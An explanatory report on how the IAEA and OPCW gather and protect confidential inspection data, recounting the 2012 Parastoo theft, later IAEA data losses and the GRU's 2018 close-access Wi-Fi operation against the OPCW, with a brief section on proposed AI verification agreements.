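# Cyber intrusions into verification organizations and the protection of inspection data

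## What inspectorates collect and why it must stay confidential

An international inspectorate checks whether states are keeping an agreement. Two long-established ones are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which deals with nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Neither can check a state without learning things that the state, or a company on its territory, would like to keep hidden. An inspector who wants to confirm how much of a chemical a factory made last year has to look at the factory's books, which also show who bought it. Once the inspectorate has a copy, an intruder can go after whichever copy is less well protected. Someone stole data from an IAEA server in 2012, and Russia tried to hack the OPCW in 2018.

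The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* defines safeguards as technical measures for verifying that states do not misuse nuclear facilities or divert nuclear material from peaceful uses. States accept them by agreement, and the IAEA counted 191 states with agreements in force on 30 June 2025. The method is largely bookkeeping. A national office measures the nuclear material that the state receives, produces, ships and loses, and the state reports the totals to the IAEA, according to a tutorial by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks. Inspectors then count and measure fuel assemblies and containers and compare the results with the declared figures and the operator's records, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine. Cameras and seals cover the time between visits. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility*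 (2026) gives the figures for 2025 as nearly 3,000 field verifications, nearly 1,000 samples, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 seals.

The OPCW administers the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and obliges states to destroy any they hold. Part of its work takes place in ordinary factories, because many industrial chemicals can also serve as weapons or as ingredients for them. The treaty sorts these chemicals into three lists: Schedule 1 for those with little or no peaceful use, Schedule 2 for those with limited commercial use, and Schedule 3 for those that industry makes in large quantities. According to the OPCW's *Inspectorate Division* page, inspectors also investigate alleged chemical attacks and carry out challenge inspections, in which one state demands a check on another at very short notice.

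### One inspection from start to finish

The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016) takes British firms through an OPCW inspection in enough detail to show what the inspectors learn at each point. For a plant that works with a Schedule 2 chemical, the process begins with a declaration, the formal statement in which a host (the state or company that receives the inspectors) tells the inspectorate what it has and does. The company sends its figures to the UK National Authority, a government office, for submission to the OPCW. A site can be inspected if one of its plants handled more than a set amount of the chemical in any of the previous three years, or expects to in the next year. The limit is ten kilograms, one metric ton or ten metric tons, depending on the chemical. The declaration is already commercially sensitive, since a competitor could learn about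 a firm's activity from it. It does not cover the manufacturing process, so the inspectors arrive with little idea of how the plant works.

The OPCW gives at least 48 hours' notice before its inspectors reach a Schedule 2 site. The notice is sensitive because it names the inspectors and gives the time and place of their arrival, the information someone would need to follow them. In the UK, officials meet the team at the airport, check its equipment against an approved list and escort the inspectors to the plant.

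At the site, the company gives a briefing of up to three hours, covering the layout, with a map, and where and how much it produces each year. Officials suggest handing over organisation charts as well. The team then walks through the plant and typically asks to see control rooms, laboratories, pilot plants, waste treatment, warehouses and even the security offices. By this stage the inspectors have learned a good deal that has nothing to do with chemical weapons, and the host may use measures called managed access to limit how much more they see. It can cover equipment with sheets, log off computers, or let the inspectors pick one filing cabinet at random instead of opening them all. The UK government warns companies to use these measures sparingly, because a firm that routinely shrouds everything will look as if it has something to hide. A company that uses them must still demonstrate compliance.

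After the walk, inspectors at a Schedule 2 site go through records for the previous three calendar years and the current year to date. They check for a mass balance, in which the amount of chemical the plant bought, imported or made equals the amount it sold, exported, used up, threw away or still has in stock. If the two amounts do not match, some of the chemical is unaccounted for. For this check the team needs production logs, sales orders, invoices, import and export papers and delivery notes. These documents, the inspectors' notes and any measurements they take are the raw data of the inspection, meaning everything that people and instruments record before anyone analyses it. The business records are also the most commercially valuable material the team handles, because they show a firm's customers, its suppliers and the size of each order. Occasionally the inspectors also ask for chemical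 samples, which site staff take while the inspectors watch. The samples are analysed on site if the facilities exist.

The team locks and seals its workroom whenever it goes out. Some information still leaves the room every evening, in a situation report that the team sends to headquarters over a fax line the host provides.

Inspectors use the raw data to reach a finding, a conclusion about whether the declaration is accurate. OPCW inspectors have three markings for problems. "Gather further information" covers small discrepancies such as a wrong address. An "issue requiring further attention" may mean a plant that the company should have declared but did not. An "uncertainty" means that the team could not settle the question because records were missing or access was refused. Uncertainties are very rare, and other governments take them as a sign that the state is breaking the treaty. A finding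 can therefore hurt a host as much as a stolen invoice can, and a draft leaked before the host has responded could do harm that a corrected version would not undo.

Within 24 hours of finishing the inspection, the inspectors show the host a preliminary report, the two sides discuss errors and business secrets in it, and the plant agrees to its classification level. British officials then check that the team has erased its computer drives and is taking no documents without the plant's consent. A final report follows, usually within two weeks. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which is part of the treaty, the report may contain only facts relevant to compliance, and photographs or plans that inspectors need only for one facility may stay locked up there. This kind of inspection therefore produces a large amount of raw data that exists for a few days and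 a short report that goes to The Hague.

Nuclear inspection follows the same order, but it collects much more raw data and the visit has no clear end. The IAEA's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7* describes cameras that take pictures at intervals of one second to ten minutes or more. Software picks out the frames that show movement, and inspectors compare those with the operations the plant has reported. Some instruments send their readings to the agency in real time, while others store them until an inspector comes. One monitor, first installed at Natanz in Iran in January 2016, sits on the pipes of a uranium enrichment plant. It measures the share of uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, in the gas and can transmit the result to Vienna in real time. Over months, readings like these would give an outsider a fair picture of when the plant runs and how well.

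The IAEA's published conclusions are very short compared with the data it collects. For 2024 it concluded for 75 states that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". For 61 others it could conclude this only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they also had undeclared material. Almost everything that a spy or a competitor would want is in the unpublished images, readings and ledgers behind these conclusions.

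A host that hands over nothing to protect its secrets leaves inspectors unable to verify its compliance. The IAEA (2026) reported that it had written to Iran on 29 January 2026 to explain that, without declarations, status reports and access to check them, it would not be able to conclude that no declared nuclear material had been diverted. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits what a host must reveal by requiring the OPCW to ask for only the minimum information its work needs. The OPCW (2008) explained to national authorities that staff judge how sensitive an item is by the damage that disclosure could do to a state, a firm, a person or the OPCW itself, and by the advantage it could give to somebody else. Damage to the OPCW matters because inspection depends on cooperation. A government that expects its secrets to leak has a reason to declare less and shroud more, and the findings then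 rest on less evidence.

### Confidentiality, integrity and how data gets out

An inspectorate needs both confidentiality, meaning that nobody reads its data without authorization, and integrity, meaning that nobody alters it. It can lose one while keeping the other. If somebody edited a crane out of the pictures from a camera above a spent-fuel pond, the pool where used reactor fuel cools, no secret would escape, but the inspectors might well report that all was in order. A thief who copies files without changing them exposes the host's secrets but leaves the findings sound.

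Much of the IAEA's equipment exists to protect integrity. Its most common seal is a metal cap with a number and unique marks on the inside, which the agency records before it issues the seal. An inspector later brings the cap back to Vienna, where staff compare the marks with the record. The seal shows whether somebody has opened the container since the last visit, but it does not keep any information secret.

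Confidentiality depends heavily on encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. A thief who copies an encrypted file cannot read it without the key, so it matters who has the key and where it is kept. In the IAEA's newer cameras, the cryptographic secrets sit in a protected core with the optical sensor and the critical electronics, and the core has an active mechanism to reveal tampering. Analysts cannot work on scrambled pictures, however, so the inspectorate eventually has to decrypt them. From then on, the data's safety depends on the computer that holds it and the person using that computer.

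Network separation keeps the computers that hold sensitive data off the office network and the internet. At the Rokkasho plant in Japan, which extracts plutonium and uranium from spent fuel, monitoring instruments send their data to an IAEA centre at the plant over a dedicated secure network. A remote attacker has no direct route into such a network, but could still reach it by first taking over a machine that staff also connect to outside networks. Someone with physical access could use a memory stick.

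An insider is a person with legitimate access who passes data on or alters it, deliberately or through carelessness. Encryption and network separation do little against insiders, who already have the key and access to the separated network. The OPCW tries to limit what any one person can do by giving staff access only to what their task requires. It also has them sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after their employment ends.

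News coverage tends to blur the difference between an intrusion and a leak. An intrusion is unauthorized entry into a computer system, whether or not the intruder takes anything. A leak occurs when protected data reaches someone with no right to it, and it need not involve a computer, since an inspector can leak data in conversation. After many intrusions, no one can prove that data leaked, which makes the damage hard to estimate.

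### Where agreements on AI stand

No treaty inspectorate exists for artificial intelligence. The closest equivalents are a new dialogue between Washington and Beijing and voluntary commitments in the United States, including the White House accord of September 2026 and companies' pledges to admit outside evaluators.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to the dialogue when they met in September 2026. It would convene by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The two governments also agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the leaders would take the dialogue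 further at their next meeting, due in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These measures are some way short of a right to inspect each other's data centres, which house the computers that companies use to train and run AI models. Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails.

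Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA, which would grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes and reach trial audits and inspections of data centres in its fifth phase. Scher and Thiergart (2024) begin the case for inspections in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* with the fact that a state could gain an advantage by secretly breaking an AI agreement, so the other parties would want evidence of compliance and could not rely on goodwill. Most of the technical tools that might supply such evidence from a distance need years of further research, but inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras straight away. An agency that did so would hold information about chips, computing work and perhaps the models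 themselves, all of which companies and governments guard closely.

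## The theft from an IAEA server in 2012

On 25 November 2012, a group calling itself Parastoo published the contact details of more than 100 experts who worked with the IAEA. Parastoo is Farsi for "swallow" and also an Iranian girl's name. The group was previously unknown, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear agency reports being hacked* (2012). The agency was investigating Iran's nuclear activities at the time, but the group complained about Israel.

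Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, although most observers believe it has them. The Otago Daily Times explained that Israel has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would require it to give them up and open its reactor at Dimona, in the southern desert. In a statement titled "Parastoo Hacks IAEA", the group called on the listed experts to sign a petition for an open IAEA investigation at Dimona.

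### From the first posting to the agency's answers

The IAEA confirmed the theft on Tuesday 27 November. Its spokeswoman, Gill Tudor, said that the agency deeply regretted the publication of information "stolen from an old server that was shut down some time ago", according to DW's *Hackers steal atomic contacts* (2012). She did not say who might have done it.

At a news conference on Thursday 29 November, the agency's Director General, Yukiya Amano, said that the hacking had happened several months earlier, so the thieves had held the list for some time before they published it. He was confident that they had not taken safeguards information, meaning data from inspections. Space Daily reported that he said in the same answer that the agency did not know everything, and then that it did not "know anything yet" because it was still analysing the case.

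These remarks are easier to reconcile if the agency kept its inspection data on other machines. Amano could then have ruled out the loss of safeguards data because he knew which server the thieves had entered, even before he knew what they had done there. If this inference about his reasoning is right, his assurance depended on staff never having copied inspection files to the old server, which would take time to check.

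Hours later Parastoo posted a second statement, dated 29 November. According to The Forward's *Hackers Claim To Have 'Confidential' IAEA Information*, the group said it was publishing more data "to prove our ability to gain access to highly sensitive information". It said the new material included confidential documents, satellite images, official letters and presentations, and came from "one of IAEA's new servers that we have access to". This was a more serious claim than the first, because an intruder in a working server can keep reading new files as they arrive, rather than only what staff left on an old one. The next day the IAEA declined to comment on the new claim.

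Amano discussed the theft again on 6 December in Washington, at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. He said a group had broken into the agency's computer system a few months earlier and stolen personal information about scientists working on peaceful uses of nuclear energy. He repeated that the group had taken no sensitive information about inspections, and added that this was not the first attempt to break in, according to Reuters' *Recent hacking of U.N. nuclear agency not first attempt* (2012). The investigation was still under way.

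### What outsiders could check

The IAEA confirmed that someone had broken into one server and stolen experts' contact details. It did not confirm Parastoo's claims to have accessed a newer server and stolen confidential documents. The public evidence for those claims was the group's own statements and the files it posted.

When the second batch appeared, nobody could immediately confirm whether the files were authentic. Mark Hibbs, a nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment research institute, looked at the satellite images and told reporters it was not obvious to him that they contained sensitive or confidential IAEA data. His remark leaves open whether the images came from the agency. Inspectorates use satellite images to look for undeclared activity, but many other people use such images too, and an image from an IAEA computer need not be secret.

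The list of experts was easier to check, because it consisted of names. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control specialist, examined it in *IAEA Hacking* (2012), a post on his blog, Arms Control Wonk. He did not know anyone on it, which was odd for a list of people supposedly involved in nuclear inspections. After looking up what some of them did, he concluded that, as best he could tell, they worked with the IAEA's Atomic and Molecular Data Unit. The unit maintains databases for fusion energy research on how atoms and molecules collide and emit radiation, and on how particles behave when they strike solid surfaces.

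The IAEA promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and verifies that states do not misuse it. Lewis judged that the people on the list helped with the promotional work and had nothing to do with safeguards, nuclear weapons or Israel. Amano's 6 December description of the victims agrees with this.

Lewis also reported that the group's next message appeared to claim a hack of the IAEA's Nuclear Data Services, which supply reference data to scientists. If so, Parastoo may have told the truth about accessing a newer server but exaggerated the value of its contents. A database for outside researchers has to be reachable from outside the agency, which makes it easier to attack and less likely to hold anything confidential.

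The postings give Amano's assurance some support. Parastoo wanted to embarrass the agency and prove that it could reach sensitive information, so it had a strong reason to publish its best material, yet the files that Hibbs and Lewis examined did not look like inspection data. The group could still have held something back. Its first message told the IAEA that "critical information is safe with us", which implied that it had more.

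Nobody has publicly established who Parastoo were. The case that the group was Iranian rests on its name, its anger about Israel and the timing, since suspected Iranian cyber attacks had increased that year. None of this is strong evidence. Anyone can choose a Farsi name, and Arab states as well as Iran often call for an investigation of Israel's nuclear activities. Iranian officials tended to deny involvement in such attacks and said that their own oil and communications firms were under attack. Lewis described Parastoo only as a group presenting itself as Iranian.

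### How a retired server could still leak

Press accounts differ on whether the agency shut the server down before or after the theft. Tudor's statement of 27 November suggests that the server was already out of use, and Dawn reported that IAEA experts had been working to remove a "possible vulnerability" in it before the hack. Space Daily, however, reported that the agency said the server had "since" been shut down, which could mean after the theft. Lewis believed that the group had somehow acquired an old server that nobody had wiped.

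If the server was already out of use, the weak point was that it still held data that was no longer needed. A disk keeps its contents after the server is shut down, and ordinary deletion usually removes only the entry that tells the computer where a file is, so the file stays readable until something else overwrites it. To dispose of the data, staff have to overwrite the whole disk, destroy it, or, if it is encrypted, destroy the key.

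A server described as "shut down" can also still be switched on. An organization that replaces a server normally moves the service to a new machine and may leave the old one connected for a while in case something was missed. The old machine is attractive to an intruder because administrators tend to stop installing security updates on it and reading its logs. It is not publicly known whether Parastoo came in over a network or obtained the hardware.

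If the server was still in use when the thieves got in, staff made a different mistake by leaving the data on an old machine they knew might be vulnerable while they worked on the problem. Moving the list elsewhere first would have protected the experts even if the repair came too late.

In both cases the agency also needed to know what had been on the machine. Lewis guessed that the IAEA had no idea what else was on the server, and doubted that Parastoo knew either. He had no inside knowledge, but the problem is common. Staff use a server for years, save copies of files on it and then move on. Unless somebody keeps an inventory, investigators have to reconstruct the contents from old backups and people's memories, and the inspectorate cannot tell governments exactly which of their files are safe.

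### Threats against the people on the list

The list of names and email addresses was useful to Parastoo because it linked more than 100 people to the IAEA, and the group used that link to threaten them. The names and addresses alone would not usually be considered very secret, and many scientists print their addresses on their papers.

In the first posting, as Lewis quoted it, the group said it had evidence of dangerous operations at Dimona, and that anyone who gave the IAEA technical help could be considered a "partner in crime" if an accident happened there. In that event, it said, it would publish the whereabouts of everyone on the list, along with personal and professional details. Lewis took this to mean that the experts had to sign the petition or face exposure, though he called the threat vague.

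In a second threat, unrelated to the petition, the group said it would publish more personal information if the killing of Iranians linked to the country's nuclear programme continued, according to RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster. DW quoted the group's warning against "another sip of motorbike & magnet bomb cocktail", a reference to attacks in which motorcyclists fixed magnetic bombs to their victims' cars. Earlier in 2012 Iran had accused Israel and the United States over the death of one of its leading scientists, and Israel had blamed Iran for attempts on Israeli officials abroad, including a magnetic bomb in New Delhi. Experts whose whereabouts the group might publish therefore had reason to fear for their safety.

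The people on the list could do nothing to meet either demand. They did not inspect anything, and one of those threatened was a Chinese scientist who builds databases. They also had no influence over Israel, and the IAEA itself, as Lewis pointed out, had no authority to open the investigation the petition asked for.

The OPCW's test of sensitivity considers the damage that disclosure could do to a person as well as to a state or a firm. It would therefore treat such a list more seriously than a scale based on state secrets alone. An inspectorate also has a practical reason to take the list seriously. It relies on outside specialists who have other jobs and can decline the work, and some may do so if helping the agency exposes them to threats.

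### The infected computers of 2013

On 21 October 2013 the IAEA sent member states a confidential note about a different problem, malware that had infected some of the agency's computers during the preceding months, according to Euro Weekly News (2013). The computers were in common areas of the Vienna International Centre, which houses the agency's headquarters.

The agency believed that the malware had compromised data on some visitors' USB drives, including during the September meetings of the 35-nation Board of Governors and the General Conference of all member states. A spokesman, Serge Gas, said that "no data from the IAEA network has been affected", according to *UN atomic agency suffers 'malware' attack* (2013). The agency also believed that the drives had not become infected and could not spread the malware. If that is correct, delegates did not carry it home to their ministries on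 the drives.

Computers in common areas are for people without an account on the agency's network. A delegate might plug in a drive to open or print a document, which would expose whatever else was stored on it. The agency said its own network was unaffected, which suggests that these machines were separate from it, but the separation did not protect the visitors. Member states receive confidential IAEA reports, and a delegate's drive could well have held one. An intruder could therefore have obtained agency documents without entering the agency's network, although the IAEA did not say that this had happened.

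The IAEA did not name the malware or a suspect. Infosecurity Magazine's *UN Nuclear Agency Computers Infected with Malware* said Parastoo or another Iranian group was likely responsible, but it based this on the earlier theft and the meaning of Parastoo's name. The two incidents do not look much alike, because Parastoo announced its own theft and posted what it had stolen, while the agency itself disclosed the 2013 incident.

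### Agency documents in Iranian hands

The most damaging loss the IAEA has reported may not have been a cyber intrusion. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)*, a confidential report to member states on 31 May 2025, the agency wrote that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had actively collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. At a press conference covered in NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*, Amano's successor, Rafael Grossi, dated the episode to "a few years ago". Asked whether the papers were Iranian ones that Israel had seized and passed to the agency, he said no, and mentioned documents received from member states and the agency's own assessments.

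Iran called the accusation "slanderous" and said the agency had made it without proof. The IAEA has not published the evidence, so outsiders have only the two sides' statements to judge by.

According to Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, the documents included questions that inspectors intended to ask in upcoming inspections. These would have been more useful to Iran than any list of physicists. Inspectors learn a good deal from how a host answers unexpected questions, but a host that has read them beforehand can agree on answers, prepare the paperwork and clear out a room. Copying files usually does not compromise an inspectorate's findings, but this theft could have spoiled evidence that the inspectors had yet to collect. The IAEA warned that the episode could undermine its work in Iran.

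Albright and colleagues note that the agency's report does not explain how Iran obtained the documents. Hackers could have taken them from an IAEA computer or from a government that had received copies, or somebody with legitimate access could have handed them over. The public record therefore supports calling this a leak but does not show that anyone broke into an IAEA system.

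## The Russian attempt on the OPCW in 2018

On 13 April 2018 Dutch officers stopped four Russians who had Wi-Fi hacking equipment in the boot of a rented car parked next to the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. The case is better documented than the IAEA's losses because the men left their equipment behind and the Dutch, British and American governments published much of what they learned. The fullest account is the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague*, the text of a press conference by the minister, Ank Bijleveld, and the director of the military intelligence service (MIVD), Onno Eichelsheim. They identified the four as officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and described a close-access operation, meaning hacking from near the target.

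### Four days in The Hague

Aleksei Morenets, Evgenii Serebriakov, Oleg Sotnikov and Aleksey Minin flew from Moscow to Amsterdam on Tuesday 10 April. All four had diplomatic passports, and an employee of the Russian embassy escorted them at the airport. On Wednesday they rented a Citroën C3. The MIVD noticed them that day during its routine tracking of foreign states' agents. Using intelligence from a partner service, it identified their technology and worked out that they were scouting for a close-access operation. By Thursday it knew their target was the OPCW. Photographs from Minin's camera confirmed this.

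On Friday the car was parked at the Marriott Hotel, next to the OPCW's headquarters, with its rear facing the building. The equipment in the boot could break into Wi-Fi networks, identify their users and intercept log-in data. An antenna lay under a jacket, aimed at the headquarters. At 4:45 p.m. the MIVD intervened and escorted the men out of the country the same day.

US prosecutors added details in the indictment, *United States of America v. Aleksei Sergeyevich Morenets* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, 2018). The team had stayed at two hotels beside the headquarters. The team could control the equipment from a laptop or over a mobile connection, so nobody had to sit in the car. Serebriakov's backpack held more equipment, including a Wi-Fi Pineapple, a small device that can pose as a legitimate Wi-Fi network. These devices cost about 100 dollars, according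 to *The GRU close access operation against the OPCW in perspective* (2018), a post on the Electrospaces blog.

Official accounts differ on how far the team got. The minister's letter to parliament, in the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Disruption of a GRU cyber operation in The Hague* (2018), describes the men as "making preparations" to hack into the OPCW's networks. Eichelsheim said the equipment was in operation on Friday afternoon, and US prosecutors also wrote that the team had switched it on before the MIVD intervened. The Dutch government maintains that it prevented the team from hacking OPCW systems. The government has the equipment but has not said how long it ran or whether it had picked up anyone's log-in by a quarter to five.

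The evidence linking the men to the GRU is much stronger than any linking Parastoo to Iran. Some of their phones were first activated on 9 April near the Moscow phone mast closest to a GRU barracks, the address of Unit 26165. Morenets was carrying a receipt for a taxi to the airport from the street behind that barracks. Western governments attribute the hacking group known as APT28 or Fancy Bear to the same unit, and the United States had already charged some of the unit's officers over the 2016 hacking of the Democratic Party.

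The men took some precautions. They carried rubbish out of their hotel room to throw away elsewhere, and they tried to disable their equipment when the MIVD caught them. But Serebriakov's laptop still listed the Wi-Fi networks it had joined on earlier trips. The Electrospaces post attributes this to a judgement in Moscow that the men were unlikely to be caught in the Netherlands. That seems more likely than incompetence, given what prosecutors say the same men had achieved elsewhere.

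### Why the team came in person

Organizations concentrate many of their defences where their network meets the internet. An attacker in Moscow has to get past a firewall, which refuses connections that nobody inside has asked for, and filters that catch many malicious emails. Wi-Fi offers another way in because its radio signal reaches beyond the building. Someone in the car park next door can receive it, or from farther away with a good antenna. Phones and laptops also tend to reconnect to networks they have used before, so a device that imitates one of those networks may get them to connect. The firewall doesn't block these attacks, because the traffic reaches the car without crossing the internet.

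The team wanted log-ins because a stolen username and password let an intruder enter the network as a member of staff. To anyone monitoring the network, the intrusion looks like normal staff activity. The intruder can read whatever that employee can read and, if the organization allows remote work, can continue from another country after the team has left. According to US prosecutors, a travelling GRU team would break into the Wi-Fi and then transfer its access to colleagues in Russia.

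They also allege that the GRU usually tried to hack its targets remotely first, and sent a team if it failed to capture log-ins or if the captured accounts did not give access to the information it wanted. Officials in London told PoliticsHome that this had happened with the OPCW. The published evidence partly supports their account. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) describes spearphishing in April 2018 aimed at the OPCW's investigation of a nerve agent poisoning in England. Spearphishing emails are written to trick particular people into giving up a password or opening a malicious file. But the 2020 charges concern another GRU unit, 74455, and neither set of charges shows that its emails had failed before the car arrived.

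The remote attempts continued after the Dutch sent the four home. In May 2018 GRU hackers emailed OPCW employees while posing as Swiss federal authorities, according to the UK government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought these employees were probably about to attend a conference in Spiez, a Swiss town with a laboratory that works for the OPCW. It judged with high confidence that the GRU was "almost certainly" responsible.

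### What stolen log-ins opened elsewhere

According to US charges, Morenets and Serebriakov had already used close access against anti-doping organizations. These organizations do work similar to an inspectorate's, collecting samples and private records, and their findings can shut a country's athletes out of the Olympics. They had exposed a Russian state doping programme, and Russia lost 111 athletes from the 2016 Summer Games as a result.

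In September 2016 the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) hosted a conference at a hotel in Lausanne. Morenets and Serebriakov checked into that hotel and another nearby, took over the conference hotel's Wi-Fi, and used it to get into the laptop of a senior official from the Canadian Centre for Ethics in Sport, Canada's anti-doping agency. The official noticed the next day, after finding a sent email that he or she had not written, with the garbled signature "Sent from my SamsunCopenhagen", but it was too late to contain the damage. Using the official's log-in, the hackers moved from the laptop into the Centre's network in Canada and stayed there for about five weeks, until the Centre took the network offline.

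The GRU got less access from stolen log-ins in two cases that began in Rio de Janeiro during the Olympic Games. It captured an International Olympic Committee official's credentials for WADA's central database, which holds drug test results, medical exemptions and the whereabouts of nearly 30,000 athletes. The hackers could read and export only the records available to that official's accounts. They also stole the log-in of a senior US Anti-Doping Agency official, which gave them access to a mailbox of more than 90,000 messages, including summaries of test results and prescribed medications. They then tried the same log-in on 33 other systems at the agency and failed every time.

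In both the Canadian and the American cases, the GRU had a senior person's valid log-in. The cases differed mostly in what that log-in opened inside each organization, and the hackers could use the Canadian one as a starting point for reaching the whole network.

From September 2016 the GRU, posing as activists called "Fancy Bears' Hack Team", published the material it had taken. According to the indictment, the releases included medical information on nearly 250 athletes from almost 30 countries, and many of the WADA documents did not match the originals. The group contacted about 186 reporters to promote the material, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*. Altered documents would be particularly hard for an inspectorate to deal with, because to prove that a published page is false it may have to produce the true one,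 which it has promised the host to keep secret.

Public sources do not show which of these outcomes a log-in from The Hague would have produced, whether the Wi-Fi served guests, office staff or both, or whether anyone could reach inspection files through it. The OPCW has separate rules for its classified data, and if staff followed them, a stolen password may have opened little beyond ordinary email. That would still have been useful to Russia, since email often contains travel plans, drafts and the names of people working on a case.

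### Spiez and Kuala Lumpur

The team had planned to continue to Switzerland. They had train tickets for 17 April and printed pictures of Russia's diplomatic premises in Geneva and Bern. On 9 April, the day before the flight to Amsterdam, Serebriakov had searched online for the laboratory in Spiez, which the OPCW accredits to analyse chemical weapons samples. US prosecutors state that the laboratory had analysed the agent used in the poisoning in England and that the team planned to target it next.

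A laboratory like Spiez is an attractive target because an inspectorate cannot do all its own analysis and has to send samples out. Some of its most sensitive results therefore exist first on a network run and defended by someone else. A break-in at Spiez could have exposed measurements from an OPCW case without a breach of the OPCW's own computers. The May emails exploited the same relationship, since OPCW staff travelling to a conference in Spiez had good reason to open a message from the Swiss authorities.

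Serebriakov's laptop had also been in Kuala Lumpur in December 2017, in a district with many of the government offices involved in investigating the downing of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. The UK government's *Minister for Europe statement* named the Malaysian attorney general's office and the police among the GRU's targets there. The laptop's logs show where it had been and which networks it had joined, but they do not by themselves show what the GRU obtained in Malaysia, and none of the three governments has published that.

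### Motive and Moscow's answer

In April 2018 the OPCW was handling two cases that mattered a great deal to Russia. The first was the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former GRU officer and double agent, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury on 4 March. Britain blamed Russia, and the OPCW was checking Britain's identification of the poison as a Novichok nerve agent, which it later confirmed. The second was a chemical attack on 7 April in the city of Douma in Syria, Russia's ally, which the OPCW was preparing to investigate. OPCW staff later leaked information from the Douma inquiry.

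The timing fits both Salisbury and Douma, though perhaps Douma slightly better. According to US prosecutors, the OPCW sent out statements about Salisbury on or about 11 and 12 April, so some of that work was no longer secret by Friday 13 April. The Douma investigation had barely begun, and an intruder who got in then could have followed it from the start, including the plans of the people who were to collect the evidence.

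Officials were less sure of the motive than much of the news coverage was. According to the Electrospaces post, Eichelsheim said the captured equipment did not show why the GRU had chosen the OPCW. The post added that officers in the field may not have needed to know. A British official told PoliticsHome that the operation's failure made its full intent hard to know, but that "judging by past form", discrediting the investigation could well have been the aim. Bijleveld was more definite, calling it an operation "aimed at undermining" the OPCW. The anti-doping cases make that plausible, but the GRU may only have wanted to learn what the inspectors knew, since seeing the evidence early helps a government facing an accusation.

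Russia denied all the accusations. Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, said on 8 October that the men had been on a routine trip. He said they "weren't hiding from anyone" when they arrived, checked into a hotel and visited the embassy, and that the Dutch had detained them without explanation and kept them from contacting the embassy (RFE/RL, *Russia Says Suspected Spy Actions Were Routine Dutch Trip*). He added that Moscow had received no complaint from the Dutch (Reuters, *Lavrov says Russians accused of spying in Netherlands were on 'routine' trip*, 2018). The ministry said the four were technical experts sent to test the cyber security of Russia's diplomatic missions.

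Some of the evidence is compatible with a trip by technicians, who would carry diplomatic passports and Wi-Fi equipment, visit the embassy, and have pictures of the missions in Geneva and Bern. Such a trip does not explain why the four men parked at the Marriott with an antenna hidden under a jacket and pointed at the OPCW, or why one of them had looked up a Swiss chemical laboratory. Russia has not offered an innocent explanation for either. However, no court has tested the evidence against the men at trial, and the US charges remain accusations.

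### How the host country protected the OPCW

An international organization has no police force or intelligence service, and its guards have no authority over a hotel's car park, so it depends on its host country for protection. The OPCW (2018) stated on the day of the press conference that the Netherlands, as host country, was in charge of "ensuring and exercising due diligence" in protecting its headquarters. Dutch ministers described their duty in similar terms. The MIVD was able to protect the OPCW on 13 April because it was already watching for foreign agents and had help from a foreign service. The Dutch lower house's official record of the minister's letter, *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (Tweede Kamer, 2018), identifies that service as British. The English version of the letter omits this.

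The OPCW itself reported more "cyber-related activities" since early 2018, which it had taken steps to counter and had told its member states about. It did not say what the activities were, whether any had succeeded or whether they were connected to the four men. Because Russia is a member state, when the OPCW warns all members about suspicious activity, the suspect also learns how much the organization has noticed.

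The MIVD stepped in on the Friday afternoon instead of watching the intruders for a while, as defenders often do, to see which files they went after. Watching might have settled the question of motive. The Electrospaces post suggests that the service may have wanted to prevent any attack on an international organization's network, and might have been freer to watch if the target had been a Dutch government agency. This is informed guesswork, but stepping in was sensible because the data belonged to the OPCW and its member states, and the Dutch had no right to put it at risk.

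The decision to send the men home was more controversial. In a December debate, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Spionage door Rusland*, the Christian Democrat Hanke Bruins Slot asked why ministers had not considered arresting and prosecuting the four or extraditing them to the United States. Governments usually expel spies who travel under diplomatic cover, partly because they want the same treatment for their own spies.

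The Dutch kept the case quiet for almost six months, then disclosed it on 4 October because the United States was about to publish its charges, which drew on information that Dutch prosecutors had supplied after an American request in August. Bijleveld said that exposing the GRU's methods would hamper its operations, and a later Tweede Kamer document on defence cyber policy presents the case as an example of deterring attacks by naming the attacker. The published photographs of the four officers will certainly have made it harder for them to travel under their own names. It is much less clear whether publicity deters the GRU as a whole, and the Dutch government offered no evidence that it does.

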